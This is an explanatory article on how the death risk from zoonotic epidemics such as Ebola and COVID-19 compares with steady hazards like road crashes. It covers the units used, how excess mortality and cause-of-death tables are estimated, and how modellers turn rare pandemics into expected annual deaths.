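# Comparing the risk of zoonotic epidemics with other causes of death

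## What is being compared, and in what units

A zoonotic epidemic is an epidemic whose pathogen passed from animals to people, whether or not it then spreads from person to person. Examples include Ebola, SARS and COVID-19. Such epidemics kill few people in most years but a great many in a few years. Everyday hazards, such as road crashes, falls and heart disease, are causes of death with steady yearly tolls, whether large or small. Health officials, insurers and journalists often compare epidemics with everyday hazards, usually to decide how much money or concern an epidemic deserves. The result depends a good deal on which years they count and which unit they use.

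### The argument from everyday hazards

On 30 October 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, *Fortune* published *5 things that will kill you before Ebola does* (Kopytoff, 2014), a list of hazards more likely than Ebola to kill an American. Ebola had by then killed one person in the United States and nearly 5,000 worldwide. Kopytoff compared those figures with yearly American deaths from other causes: more than 480,000 from smoking, over 41,000 from poisoning (mostly drug overdoses), 33,783 from car crashes, more than 32,000 from shootings, and 113 from ladder accidents at work. He advised that readers "would be far better off worrying about all the other risks", some of them thousands of times more likely to kill.

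The comparison is a common one. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, a book on the statistics of extreme events, collects other versions, in which the harmless-looking yardstick is diabetes, or people who die tangled in their bedsheets, or (early in the COVID-19 pandemic) drowning in a swimming pool. Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Over some period, hazard X killed fewer people than hazard Y.
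2. We do not alarm ourselves over Y.
3. So X is negligible.

Kopytoff does not quite reach the conclusion in the third line, that Y is negligible. The article's conclusion is relative (worry about smoking first), and that was good advice for an American smoker in October 2014. Kopytoff complains that people pay too little attention to smoking and overdoses, but does not think they are right to be calm about Y. Readers and later writers tend to add the step to "negligible", which needs more than the two premises. Smoking killed over 4,000 times as many Americans as workplace ladders did, so if a smaller toll were enough to make a hazard negligible, ladders would not belong on the list.

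To reach the conclusion, someone has to assume most of the following as well:

- **The two tolls count the same thing.** The smoking figure covers deaths from illnesses related to cigarettes, while the Ebola figure was a running tally of reported deaths from one infection.
- **The period is a fair sample of the years to come.** Kopytoff's 5,000 was the score partway through an epidemic. Bloom and Cadarette (2019), in *Infectious Disease Threats in the Twenty-First Century*, give the final reported toll as 11,325, and think even that too low.
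- **One death does not make the next more likely.** This holds for ladders. It fails for an infection that passes between people.
- **The toll was low by itself**, and would have stayed low if nobody had worked to keep it down.
- **The average describes the person.** Construction workers die in workplace ladder accidents more often than any other group, and heart disease kills mainly the old.
- **Some level of risk is small enough to ignore, and Y lies below it.** If people are wrong to be calm about Y, a comparison with Y cannot show that they may be calm about X.
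- **The hazard with more deaths has the better claim on effort**, whatever that effort would achieve.

Critics have mostly challenged the assumptions about the period and about contagion. Six days after the Fortune article, Bar-Yam (2014), in *Why are public health authorities not concerned about Ebola in the US?*, granted that Ebola was still a minor cause of death compared with malaria. But each patient in West Africa was infecting about two others, and at that rate about a thousand people are sick after ten rounds of infection and about a million after twenty. The American outbreak that Bar-Yam feared did not happen, which supports Kopytoff's advice. It gives weaker support to the argument behind that advice, because even a bad way of reasoning about rare events will give the right answer in most years.

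*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) argues that "one cannot compare" deaths from infections that multiply with deaths from car accidents, heart attacks or falls from ladders, because the two follow different statistical laws. Taken literally, this would rule out any comparison of epidemics with such causes of death, which seems too strong. A government with one health budget has to compare the hazards somehow, and disease modellers do estimate average yearly deaths from epidemics. The objection does count against the usual method of comparing last year's deaths from each.

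### Terms for diseases and for risk

The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Zoonoses* (2020) defines a zoonosis as any disease or infection that passes naturally from vertebrate animals to humans. There are over 200 known types. Spillover is the transmission of an animal pathogen to a human. Many spillovers do not lead to an outbreak. The largest death tolls occur only when the pathogen then spreads from person to person. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues treat the two steps as separate risks, a "spark" risk and a "spread" risk.

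*Principles of Epidemiology in Public Health Practice*, a training text from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, defines an epidemic as more cases than expected in a given area or group during a given period. This definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so it includes both the Zika epidemic that began in the Americas in 2015, which caused many birth defects but had no reported deaths by Bloom and Cadarette's count, and the influenza of 1918, which killed between 30 and 100 million people. A pandemic is an epidemic that covers several countries or continents and usually affects a substantial share of the people there.

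An endemic disease is constantly present in a population. Tuberculosis and malaria are endemic in many places, and Bloom and Cadarette describe them as "substantial but steady burdens". They therefore belong with the everyday hazards in a comparison of death tolls, even though they are infectious.

An epidemic disease can become endemic. HIV came from animals, later changed into strains that live only in humans, and has killed about 35 million people. Madhav and colleagues leave it out of their epidemic estimates because it is now endemic, with a well-understood pattern of yearly losses. They also leave out the deaths a new pathogen causes after it becomes established in a population, as the 1918 influenza did. These exclusions are reasonable for a modeller, and Madhav and colleagues say that they make the results a lower bound. But they also mean that an epidemic that never ends is left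 out of the epidemic total, and its later deaths are counted among everyday hazards.

In the narrow sense, used in the CDC glossary, "risk" is the probability that an event will occur, such as a person dying of some illness within a stated time. Engineers usually use a wider sense that includes the size of the loss. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) say that an analysis of risk answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Risk is then the full list of possible scenarios, each with a description, a probability and a measure of damage. Comparing epidemics with road crashes requires this wider sense, because the narrow one gives only the probability that some crash will kill someone in the country next year, which is practically 1.

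### One pair of hazards in several units

Two hypothetical hazards in a country of 50 million people help distinguish the units. The steady hazard kills 1,000 people every year. The rare hazard has a 1% chance of striking each year and kills 100,000 people when it does.

Expected annual deaths are the average yearly toll over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Insurers call the same quantity the average annual loss. If outcome *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and kills *x*ᵢ people, then

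expected annual deaths = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + …

For the steady hazard this is 1 × 1,000 = 1,000. For the rare hazard it is 0.01 × 100,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 1,000. Madhav and colleagues make the same point with a chart of hypothetical deaths over about seven years. Deaths from an endemic disease rise and fall throughout, while deaths from a pandemic appear as a single spike about a year wide. The two have similar yearly averages.

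A death count for a single year doesn't show this equality. In 99 years out of 100, on average, the country's table of causes of death lists 1,000 deaths from the steady hazard and none from the rare one. Tables covering longer periods can also miss the rare hazard. The chance of no strike is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, over ten years, and still 37% over a century.

Published tables can miss an epidemic because they skip years. The cause-of-death and disability figures in WHO's *Global Health Estimates 2021* (2024) are available for download for 2000, 2010, 2015, 2019, 2020 and 2021, which leaves out the SARS epidemic of 2002–2003 and its 774 deaths.

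The "negligible" argument can wrongly dismiss either hazard in this pair, although both have the same expected deaths and neither changes from year to year. In an ordinary year, the rare hazard kills fewer people than the steady one, and nobody is alarmed about the steady one, so the rare one seems negligible. In a year when the rare hazard strikes, the steady one kills a hundredth as many people, so anyone used to the rare hazard could dismiss the steady one on the same grounds.

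The remaining units adjust the death count for the size of the population, for the victims' ages, or for illness short of death.

A mortality rate is the number of deaths in a period divided by the population, usually given per 100,000 people. The steady hazard, which kills 1,000 people a year in a population of 50 million, has a rate of 2 per 100,000 a year. Rates allow comparison between countries of different sizes, provided the reader checks the base. Madhav and colleagues give deaths per 10,000, so their figures look ten times smaller than the same rates in most tables.

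A **micromort** is a one-in-a-million chance of death. The engineer Ronald Howard proposed the unit. *Understanding uncertainty* (Spiegelhalter and Pearson, 2010) dates the proposal to the 1970s, while Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk* dates it to 1980. The unit is useful because it turns awkward small fractions into whole numbers. A general anaesthetic carries a risk of death of about 1 in 100,000, or about 10 micromorts, and running a marathon carries 7. The steady hazard's annual risk of 2 per 100,000 is 20 micromorts per person, about the same as two general anaesthetics.

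Every figure in micromorts needs an exposure attached (per operation, per race, per year), and it also matters how many deaths the figure is based on. The United States had roughly 312 million residents in 2011, so its crash deaths that year come to about 108 micromorts per person. The single American Ebola death that Kopytoff could count by the end of October 2014 comes to about 0.003. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a frequency, the outcome of repeated trials, from a probability, which expresses a state of knowledge. The crash figure is a frequency based on tens of thousands of deaths, and it serves well enough as a probability for the following year. The Ebola figure is calculated the same way from only one death, so it is a very weak basis for estimating the next year's probability.

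**Years of life lost** weights each death by the number of years the person could still have expected to live. Suppose the steady hazard kills mainly old people, with 10 years left on average, and the rare hazard kills younger people, with 40 years left. The steady hazard then takes 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 years of life every year. A strike of the rare hazard takes 100,000 × 40 = 4 million, which averages 40,000 a year, four times as many as the steady hazard even though their expected deaths are equal.

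Conventions differ widely on how long someone who died "could have expected to live". The CDC glossary defines the years lost as those between the age at death and a chosen cut-off, such as 65 or current life expectancy. With a cut-off of 65, a death at 70 counts as no years lost. WHO's method uses a standard life expectancy at birth of 92 years, so the same death counts as at least 22 years lost.

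**Disability-adjusted life year (DALY).** One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. The total for a disease is its years of life lost plus its years lived with disability. According to Our World in Data (2024), WHO calculates the disability part by multiplying the number of people who have a condition by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. If the rare hazard strikes and leaves 500,000 survivors ill for a year with a condition of weight 0.1, their illness adds 500,000 × 0.1 = 50,000 DALYs to the 4 million years lost through death.

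| Unit | Steady hazard, any year | Rare hazard, ordinary year | Rare hazard, year of a strike | Rare hazard, yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 2 | 0 | 200 | 2 |
| Micromorts per person | 20 | 0 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Years of life lost | 10,000 | 0 | 4,000,000 | 40,000 |
| DALYs | 10,000 | 0 | 4,050,000 | 40,500 |

People who make the "negligible" argument usually compare the first two columns of figures, but comparing average tolls requires the first and last columns.

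Even the last column leaves out the difference between an unlikely disaster and a frequent small loss. Kaplan and Garrick object to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it treats them as equal, though they think the two are "clearly not the same thing at all". They consider a single number too small a concept for risk and would draw a curve instead. For deaths, this is the exceedance curve, which shows the yearly probability of an event that kills at least a given number of people. If a whole year's accidents count as one event, the steady hazard's curve stays at 100% up to 1,000 deaths and then drops to zero. The rare hazard's curve stays at 1% up to 100,000 deaths. The return period is one divided by the yearly probability, which is 100 years for the rare hazard. This is an average gap, so two events can occur less than 100 years apart.

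How much it should matter that the rare hazard's deaths come all at once is partly a question of values and partly a practical one. Bloom and Cadarette point out that a large outbreak can overwhelm hospitals and so add deaths from unrelated illnesses. A country that copes with 1,000 deaths every year may also not cope with 100,000 in a single year. If the invented figure of 100,000 leaves out those extra deaths, the rare hazard's true average is above 1,000 a year.

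## How epidemic deaths are counted and assigned to a cause

Unlike the exact tolls in the last example, real death tolls come from death certificates and, where certificates are missing, from statistical models. The two sources can give very different numbers for the same disease, especially a new infection that doctors cannot yet test for.

### From a death to a row in a table

Where death registration works well, a doctor fills in a certificate that lists the chain of conditions leading to the death. If someone catches influenza, develops pneumonia and dies of respiratory failure, the certificate should list all three in order. Statisticians then choose the underlying cause, which is the disease or injury that started the chain (here influenza). They give it a code from the International Classification of Diseases, WHO's standard list, and count the deaths under each code to make the national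 table.

A cause-of-death table lists each death once, under one cause. Smoking, which ranked first on Kopytoff's list of American hazards, has no row in such a table because it is a risk factor, not a disease. Deaths from smoking are counted under lung cancer, heart disease and other illnesses, so a comparison of smoking with heart disease counts some people twice.

Death certificates can be wrong or incomplete even outside an epidemic. For example, a doctor may write only "cardiac arrest", which applies to nearly every death and doesn't identify the cause. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* describes several further problems that arise in an epidemic. Health systems generally do not record COVID-19 as the cause without a positive test, so places with few tests missed many deaths. Doctors have no universal rule for when the death of an infected person counts as a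 death from the infection. In some places, political considerations seem to have prevented accurate reporting.

Many deaths are never certified. *Covid-19*, a BMJ news report by Taylor, quotes a WHO official as saying that 70 countries produce no cause-of-death certificates, and that six in ten deaths went unreported even before the pandemic. Researchers in such places often rely on verbal autopsy, in which an interviewer asks the family about the symptoms before death and a doctor or a computer program infers the likely cause. *Estimating excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Oduor, Audi and colleagues, 2023) used this method in two Kenyan communities, where field workers visited homes two or three times a year. Verbal autopsy identifies a drowning more reliably than a new respiratory infection, because a family could hardly tell the infection's symptoms from those of any other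 pneumonia.

The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), a long-running research project, turns this uneven material into one table for the whole world. The 2023 edition, by Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues (2025), in *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, draws on 55,761 data sources. The main steps are roughly these:

1. **Discard the worst data.** The researchers drop a source if it captures less than half of the deaths in a place and year, or if more than half of its entries are seriously uninformative. They call such entries "garbage codes".
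2. **Reassign the remaining garbage codes** to plausible underlying causes.
3. **Scale up for missing deaths.** Suppose a country registers 60,000 deaths, 600 of them from malaria, and demographers think that 100,000 people really died. Malaria's share is 1%, so the table shows 1,000 malaria deaths.
4. **Model the gaps.** For most causes, a program tries out many statistical models, checks how well each predicts data it has not seen, and combines the results.

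The result is a figure for every cause in every country and year, even where nobody recorded causes of death. The third step assumes that unregistered deaths have the same mix of causes as registered ones. This assumption may be acceptable for heart disease, but it is doubtful for an outbreak concentrated in villages far from a registry office.

Death counts for everyday hazards are also uncertain. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that malaria killed 670,000 people in 2023, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 261,000 to 1.26 million. The interval is almost a million deaths wide, more than their estimate of COVID-19 deaths that year.

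### Excess mortality

*A comprehensive look at the COVID-19 pandemic death toll* (Simonsen and Viboud, 2021) describes several ways to count pandemic deaths. Official reports depend on testing. Researchers can instead multiply the death rate among infected people by the share of the population infected, but this requires antibody surveys, which few places have. The older method, excess mortality, uses total deaths regardless of cause.

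Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, define it for country *c* in month *t* as

*δ*(*c*,*t*) = *Y*(*c*,*t*) − *E*(*c*,*t*)

where *Y* is the number of people who died of any cause and *E* is the number who would have died without the pandemic. If 140 people die where forecasters expected 100, the excess is 40. Dividing by the expected number gives the P-score, here 40%, which makes it easier to compare countries of different sizes and ages.

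The subtraction lumps together several kinds of death:

excess = reported deaths from the disease + unreported deaths from the disease + indirect deaths + unrelated extra deaths − averted deaths

Indirect deaths include those of patients who could not get treatment because hospitals were full. Unrelated extra deaths can come from a war, as in Armenia in 2020. Averted deaths are those that would have happened in a normal year but did not, such as the influenza deaths avoided in the unusually mild seasons of 2020 and 2021. If a disease kills 100 people, disruption kills 20 more and the country avoids 30 other deaths, the excess is 90, fewer than the disease killed.

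*Mixed effects modelling of excess mortality and COVID-19 lockdowns in Thailand* reports that Chan and colleagues found 375,235 excess deaths in the United States in 2020 and attributed 83% of them to the direct effects of COVID-19. Msemburi and colleagues point to Australia, Japan and New Zealand, which had little transmission for much of the period and little excess mortality. This suggests that disruption alone did not add many deaths on balance, at least in rich countries, though indirect and averted deaths could both have been large and cancelled out.

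The method's weak point is that nobody can observe expected deaths, *E*. Forecasters estimate them from earlier years, and WHO usually uses 2015–2019. The choice of curve can matter a lot. WHO's standard procedure gave an estimate of 195,000 excess deaths in Germany for 2020–21. WHO had scaled up the German death counts for 2016–2018 to allow for supposedly missing records, which created an artificial dip in 2019. The flexible curve WHO fitted followed that dip and so predicted too few deaths for the pandemic years. With the unadjusted counts and a straight line, the estimate of excess deaths fell to 122,000.

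Both calculations used the same number of German deaths. The first estimate had a 95% interval of 161,000 to 229,000, which excludes the second estimate. Such intervals cover uncertainty within a model and are of little help in judging whether the model was a good choice. A similar correction for Sweden raised the estimate instead, from 11,300 to 13,400.

Excess mortality also makes epidemics hard to compare with everyday hazards. Heart disease kills millions of people every year, but its excess mortality is close to zero because the expected number of deaths already includes them. To put the pandemic's toll in context, Msemburi and colleagues mention the 8.9 million people who died of ischaemic heart disease (blocked heart arteries) in 2019. This gives a sense of scale, but it compares deaths above the expected number with deaths already included in it. A stricter comparison would use deaths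 by underlying cause for both.

### WHO's figures for 2020 and 2021

WHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) gave the organisation's first estimate for 2020 and 2021. Msemburi and colleagues later put the figure at 14.83 million, with an interval from 13.23 to 16.58 million. About 4.5 million of these deaths occurred in 2020 and 10.4 million in 2021. The total is about 2.7 times the 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths that governments had reported, so the official counts missed more than nine million of the excess deaths.

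The ratio of estimated excess deaths to reported deaths varies widely between countries. The United States reported a little over 800,000 deaths against an estimated excess of 932,000, a ratio of about 1.1. India reported 481,000, according to Michigan Public (2022), against an estimated excess of 4.74 million, a ratio of about 10. France had fewer excess deaths than reported ones, while Egypt's ratio was 12 and Algeria's was over 20.

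These differences are large enough to reverse comparisons between countries. The American death rate was about seven times India's when calculated from reported deaths, but somewhat lower than India's when calculated from excess deaths.

India's health ministry rejected WHO's estimate, saying that it "strongly objects to use of mathematical models for projecting excess mortality estimates". The objection has some merit. WHO had pandemic death records for only 17 of India's 36 states and territories, and it assumed that those places kept the same share of national deaths that they had before the pandemic. The resulting interval was 3.3 to 6.5 million excess deaths over two years. Naghavi and colleagues later estimated 3.08 million COVID-19 deaths in India for 2020–2023, which is below WHO's interval even though it covers twice as many years. WHO estimated all excess deaths, not just those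 from the disease, but indirect deaths would have to be very numerous to explain the gap. Even so, the lower estimate is several times the official count of 481,000, so the objection does little to support that count.

The two projects reach nearly the same global total, but their yearly figures differ. Naghavi and colleagues estimate 5.47 million COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 9.42 million in 2021, or 14.89 million together. Their figure is a million higher than WHO's excess for 2020 and almost a million lower for 2021. The estimates for India are also far apart, so the similar totals are weaker evidence that they are right than they appear. WHO had monthly national death records from only 100 countries, including 6 of the 47 in its Africa region. For countries with no usable records, it predicted deaths from factors such as test results, lockdown rules, temperature and the prevalence of diabetes.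 Observed death records nevertheless account for most of the global excess, and a total near 15 million is much better supported than the reported 5.42 million.

Excess mortality also lets researchers compare COVID-19 with pandemics that predate modern testing. Msemburi and colleagues estimate that excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic equalled 0.06% of the world's population in 2020 and 0.13% in 2021. The estimates for the influenza pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009 are 0.04%, 0.03% and 0.005%. The 1918 pandemic killed about 1% of the world's population, which would be 75 million people in the population of 2020.

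### Counted COVID-19 deaths against estimated influenza deaths

In the spring of 2020, American officials often played down COVID-19 by comparing it with seasonal influenza. About 65,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by early May, and the CDC put influenza deaths at up to 61,000 a season. These figures made the two diseases look about equally deadly, even though hospitals in the worst-hit areas were running short of ventilators, which had not happened in any influenza season.

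Faust and del Rio (2020), in *Assessment of Deaths From COVID-19 and From Seasonal Influenza*, traced confusion in comparing the two diseases to the way the CDC reports influenza deaths. The CDC's yearly influenza figures are estimates that allow for deaths not recorded as influenza, whereas the COVID-19 figure was a count. For the seasons from 2013–14 to 2018–19, the influenza estimates ranged from 23,000 to 61,000 deaths, while the counts ranged from 3,448 to 15,620. On average, the estimates were nearly six times the counts.

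Faust and del Rio compared weekly counts of COVID-19 deaths with weekly counts of influenza deaths in the United States. The country counted 15,455 COVID-19 deaths in the week ending 21 April 2020. In the peak weeks of the seven influenza seasons from 2013–14 to 2019–20, it counted between 351 and 1,626 influenza deaths, with a mean of 752.

| Comparison | COVID-19 deaths as a multiple of influenza deaths |
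|---|---|
| Counted COVID-19 deaths to the end of April 2020 against estimated influenza deaths per season | 1.0 to 2.6 |
| Counted COVID-19 deaths in one April week against counted influenza deaths in a season's peak week | 9.5 to 44.1 (mean 20.5) |

The second row is much better than the first, but its multiples are probably too high. Comparing two counts is fair only if both miss about the same share of deaths. American doctors did not have to report adult influenza deaths to the health authorities, but they did have to report COVID-19 deaths, and in April 2020 they were looking hard for COVID-19 cases that had ended in death. Faust and del Rio accept that influenza counts may be less reliable than COVID-19 counts. They also note that some deaths counted as COVID-19 deaths may have had another cause. In New York, for example, the COVID-19 count would include a patient with a known positive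 test who arrived in cardiac arrest and then died.

The official COVID-19 count still fell short overall. *Excess mortality in the United States during the first three months* (Rivera, Rosenbaum and Quispe, 2020) estimated between 100,013 and 127,501 excess deaths by 9 May, when the official toll was 78,834.

A better comparison uses estimates on both sides. If COVID-19 directly caused 83% of the 375,235 excess deaths in 2020, it killed about 311,000 Americans that year, roughly 5 to 14 times the CDC's estimate for an influenza season. That ratio is lower than the weekly counts suggest, but far above the roughly one-to-one ratio that officials were claiming.

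Forecasts need the same care. Madhav and colleagues' simulated tolls of future epidemics, for instance, cover only direct deaths. Comparing them with WHO's excess-death figures would make future epidemics look milder than past ones only because the two count deaths differently.

### The choice of year

Even when the method stays the same, COVID-19's rank among causes of death depends on the year. The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study ranks causes by age-standardised death rate, which adjusts for differences in the ages of populations.

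| | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19's rank in GBD | none | 1st | 20th |
| COVID-19 deaths | 0 | 9.42 million | 0.80 million |
| Deaths from all causes | 55.2 million | 65.9 million | 60.0 million |

*Global burden of 288 causes of death and life expectancy decomposition* notes that the previous edition of the study covered 286 causes and stopped at 2019. Until the next one came out, the latest full edition therefore did not include COVID-19, even during the worst of the pandemic.

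Road crashes are a useful comparison because the number of deaths they cause changes little from year to year. Naghavi and colleagues estimate 1.29 million road deaths in 2000 and 1.34 million in 2023. Compared with that 2023 figure, COVID-19 killed about seven times as many people in 2021 and about 60% as many in 2023. Averaging over several years smooths out these changes, but the result depends on which years are included. COVID-19 killed 18.0 million people from 2020 to 2023, or 4.5 million a year, more than three times the number killed on the roads. Averaged over the 24 years from 2000 to 2023, the same deaths come to 750,000 a year, a little over half the number of road deaths. An average that starts with the pandemic overstates the usual yearly risk, and an average that ends in 2019 excludes the pandemic entirely.

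Later editions can also change the figures for past years. Naghavi and colleagues looked for causes whose deaths rose sharply in 2020–2022 in step with COVID-19, and reassigned part of each increase to COVID-19. A ranking for 2021 may therefore differ between editions.

Ranks also depend on how finely the table divides diseases. COVID-19 has one row, while cancer is split into dozens. Cancers together killed 10.4 million people in 2023, more than COVID-19 killed in its worst year, but the largest cancer row, for the lungs and airways, has only 2.0 million deaths.

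### Where a zoonotic epidemic stops

GBD's table lists HIV with sexually transmitted infections and does not indicate that it descends from viruses of apes and monkeys. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that HIV killed 833,000 people in 2023. If HIV counts as a zoonotic epidemic, then HIV and COVID-19 together killed 1.63 million people that year, more than road crashes did. COVID-19 alone killed far fewer people than road crashes.

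Both definitions are useful. A health ministry can buy HIV drugs without knowing where the virus came from, but an estimate of how many people spillovers kill over a century should include HIV, because it is one of the deadliest spillovers on record. Madhav and colleagues would have excluded HIV even before it became endemic, because their rules also leave out "unknown unknowns", a class to which they note HIV belonged not so long ago.

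However, animal origin alone is too broad a test. Measles probably descends from a cattle virus, and the deadliest malaria parasite from one that infects gorillas, so this test would count a large share of infectious-disease deaths as deaths from zoonotic epidemics. A reasonable compromise is to count every death that results from a spillover within the period under study. For the past century or so, this includes HIV but not measles.

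Endemic zoonoses, which people keep catching from animals year after year, belong with the everyday hazards, but they raise a different problem. GBD lists some of them one by one:

| Disease | Deaths in 2000 | Deaths in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Rabies | 26,500 | 15,800 |
| Chagas disease | 10,600 | 8,400 |
| Visceral leishmaniasis | 10,100 | 4,600 |
| Yellow fever | 12,600 | 4,400 |
| Cysticercosis (pork tapeworm) | 2,400 | 1,500 |
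| Cystic echinococcosis (dog tapeworm) | 3,000 | 1,400 |
| African trypanosomiasis (sleeping sickness) | 26,500 | 1,400 |
| Ebola | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 92,000 | 37,500 |

Some of these infections also pass from person to person, often through insects, so even this total is not purely zoonotic. The rabies figure for 2023 has an uncertainty interval of 6,700 to 27,400.

Grace and colleagues (2012) reached a total about seventy times as large in *Mapping of Poverty and Likely Zoonoses Hotspots*. They attributed around 2.7 million deaths and some 2.5 billion cases of illness a year to 56 zoonoses. Most of the difference comes from gut infections that people catch from animals or animal products. GBD counts these under diarrhoeal diseases, together with infections from human sewage, and counts tuberculosis from cattle under tuberculosis. Neither row shows how many of the infections came from animals,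 so nobody can update the 2012 total by adding up the newer GBD table.

That total is probably too high for today. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that deaths from all diarrhoeal diseases, whatever their source, fell from 2.3 million in 2000 to 1.1 million in 2023. The true toll of endemic zoonoses presumably lies between 37,500 and 2.7 million deaths, or between about one thirty-sixth and twice the number of deaths from road crashes.

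## Turning rare outbreaks into average deaths per year

Tables of recent deaths usually miss large epidemics. To estimate average deaths per year from epidemics, modellers therefore list possible outbreaks, including some larger than any on record, and give each a probability. They borrowed this method from insurers, who have the same problem with earthquakes and floods.

### The area under an exceedance curve

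The area under an exceedance curve, which gives the yearly probability of an event at least as deadly as each toll, equals expected annual deaths. To see why, take an invented country where outbreaks come in three sizes and never more than one begins in a year:

| Outbreak | Yearly probability | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 8% | 1,000 |
| Medium | 1.5% | 100,000 |
| Large | 0.5% | 2,000,000 |

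Every outbreak kills at least 1,000 people, so the curve starts at 8% + 1.5% + 0.5% = 10% and stays there up to 1,000 deaths. Only medium and large outbreaks kill more than that, so the curve then drops to 2%, where it stays up to 100,000 deaths. From there to 2 million deaths it runs at 0.5%, and after that it is zero. The area under it is three rectangles, each a probability multiplied by a number of deaths:

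- 0.10 × 1,000 = 100
- 0.02 × (100,000 − 1,000) = 1,980
- 0.005 × (2,000,000 − 100,000) = 9,500

Together, the outbreaks cause an average of 11,580 deaths a year. Multiplying each death toll by its probability and adding the results gives the same total: 80 + 1,500 + 10,000 = 11,580.

The two methods agree because the area counts deaths one at a time. The chance that next year has a first outbreak death is 10%, and so is the chance that it has a thousandth. A 1,001st death needs a medium or large outbreak, which has a 2% chance. Adding up these chances for every possible death gives the average number of deaths. For a smooth curve the sum becomes an integral:

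expected annual deaths = ∫ *P*(*s*) d*s*, from *s* = 0 upwards

where *P*(*s*) is the yearly probability of more than *s* deaths.

In this country, nobody dies of an outbreak in 90% of years, so average annual deaths are far from the number in a typical year. Only one in twenty outbreaks is large, but large outbreaks account for 86% of the average. The average is therefore only as reliable as the estimated probability of a large outbreak. If that probability were 0.25% a year instead of 0.5%, expected annual deaths would fall from 11,580 to 6,580, and it would take centuries of records to tell which probability is right.

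### Chances over several years

If an event has probability *p* each year, the chance of getting through *y* years without it is (1 − *p*)ʸ. The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ʸ

Madhav and colleagues estimate a 4.2% yearly chance of a respiratory pandemic that kills at least 10 million people. Over 25 years this becomes

1 − 0.958²⁵ = 1 − 0.342 = 0.658

which matches their published figure of 66%. Over ten years the formula gives 35%, and over 73 years, roughly the world's life expectancy, about 96%. Simply multiplying 4.2% by 25 would give 105%. That is the expected number of such pandemics (1.05), which is higher than the chance of at least one because some 25-year periods would have two or more.

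The formula assumes that the yearly probability stays the same and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. The annexes to the chapter, in Disease Control Priorities' *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, show that the 66% would be 57% if the yearly probability fell by 2% a year, and 88% if it rose by 5% a year.

Any rare event looks more threatening over a longer period. The Center for Global Development, a think tank that published an earlier version of the estimates, describes the odds of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 within 25 years as roughly even. A fair comparison counts deaths from everyday hazards over 25 years too. At the 2023 rate, road crashes would kill about 33 million people in that time.

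### An estimate from past influenza pandemics

Two years before COVID-19, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, used the insurers' method to estimate expected deaths from pandemic influenza. The details of the calculation are in an earlier working paper, *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2016). They found six influenza pandemics since 1700 with substantial but moderate mortality, plus the far worse one of 1918:

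| Pandemic | Estimated deaths | Deaths per 10,000 people in the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1729 | 0.4 million | 6 |
| 1781–82 | 0.7 million | 8 |
| 1830–33 | 0.8 million | 7 |
| 1898–1900 | 1.2 million | 7 |
| 1918–20 | 20–50 million | 110–270 |
| 1957–58 | 1 million | 3 |
| 1968–69 | 1–2 million | 3–6 |

They calculated the moderate and the severe pandemics separately, with the dividing line at 10 deaths per 10,000 people.

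For moderate pandemics they used the historical record directly, assuming two per century, each killing an average of 2.5 people per 10,000. In the 2015 population of 7.35 billion, this comes to about 37,000 deaths a year. The assumed severity is lower than that of any pandemic in the table, but raising it to 6 per 10,000 would add only about 50,000 deaths a year.

For severe pandemics history offered a single example, so Fan and colleagues fitted a curve to figures from AIR Worldwide, a company that models catastrophes for insurers. The figures were for the United States, and the fitted curve is

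*P*(*s*) = 1 ÷ (1 + 5.4*s*)^(4/3)

where *s* is American deaths per 10,000 people. AIR's estimate for a virus like that of 1918 striking today was *s* = 8.8, for which the formula gives a return period of about 175 years. At *s* = 30, more than three times as deadly, the return period is still only about 875 years. An exponential curve calibrated in the same way would put it at 27 million years, while AIR's own figure was 1,000. The slowly falling curve is clearly the better match to AIR's model.

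After scaling the American figures up to the world, they estimated a 1.6% yearly chance of a severe pandemic, which would kill an average of 58 in every 10,000 people. That comes to an average of 680,000 deaths a year. Including moderate pandemics brings the total to about 720,000. They judged the uncertainty to be about 40% either way, which gives a range of 430,000 to 1 million.

The severe part of the calculation seems slightly too low because Fan and colleagues counted only the area under the curve beyond the threshold for a severe pandemic. In the invented country, the area beyond 100,000 deaths is 9,500, but large outbreaks contribute 10,000 deaths a year. The missing 500 is the rectangle to the left of the threshold, 0.005 × 100,000. Fan and colleagues' threshold of 10 deaths per 10,000 people is 7.35 million deaths, so their missing rectangle is 0.016 × 7.35 million, or about 118,000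 deaths a year. Adding it would bring the total to roughly 840,000, still within their range.

They compare the 720,000 with WHO's figures for 2011, when maternal conditions killed 280,000 people, tuberculosis 980,000, HIV 1.6 million and cancers 7.9 million. On this estimate, pandemic influenza would rank among the larger infectious causes of death, but below road crashes and well below cancer or heart disease.

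### Simulating 100,000 versions of next year

Madhav and colleagues published their chapter in 2025 in *Disease Control Priorities*, a long-running series about which health measures are worth their cost. They simulated a very large number of epidemics and built their curve from the results, rather than fitting one to past death tolls. The respiratory simulations cover new influenza viruses and new coronaviruses of animal origin.

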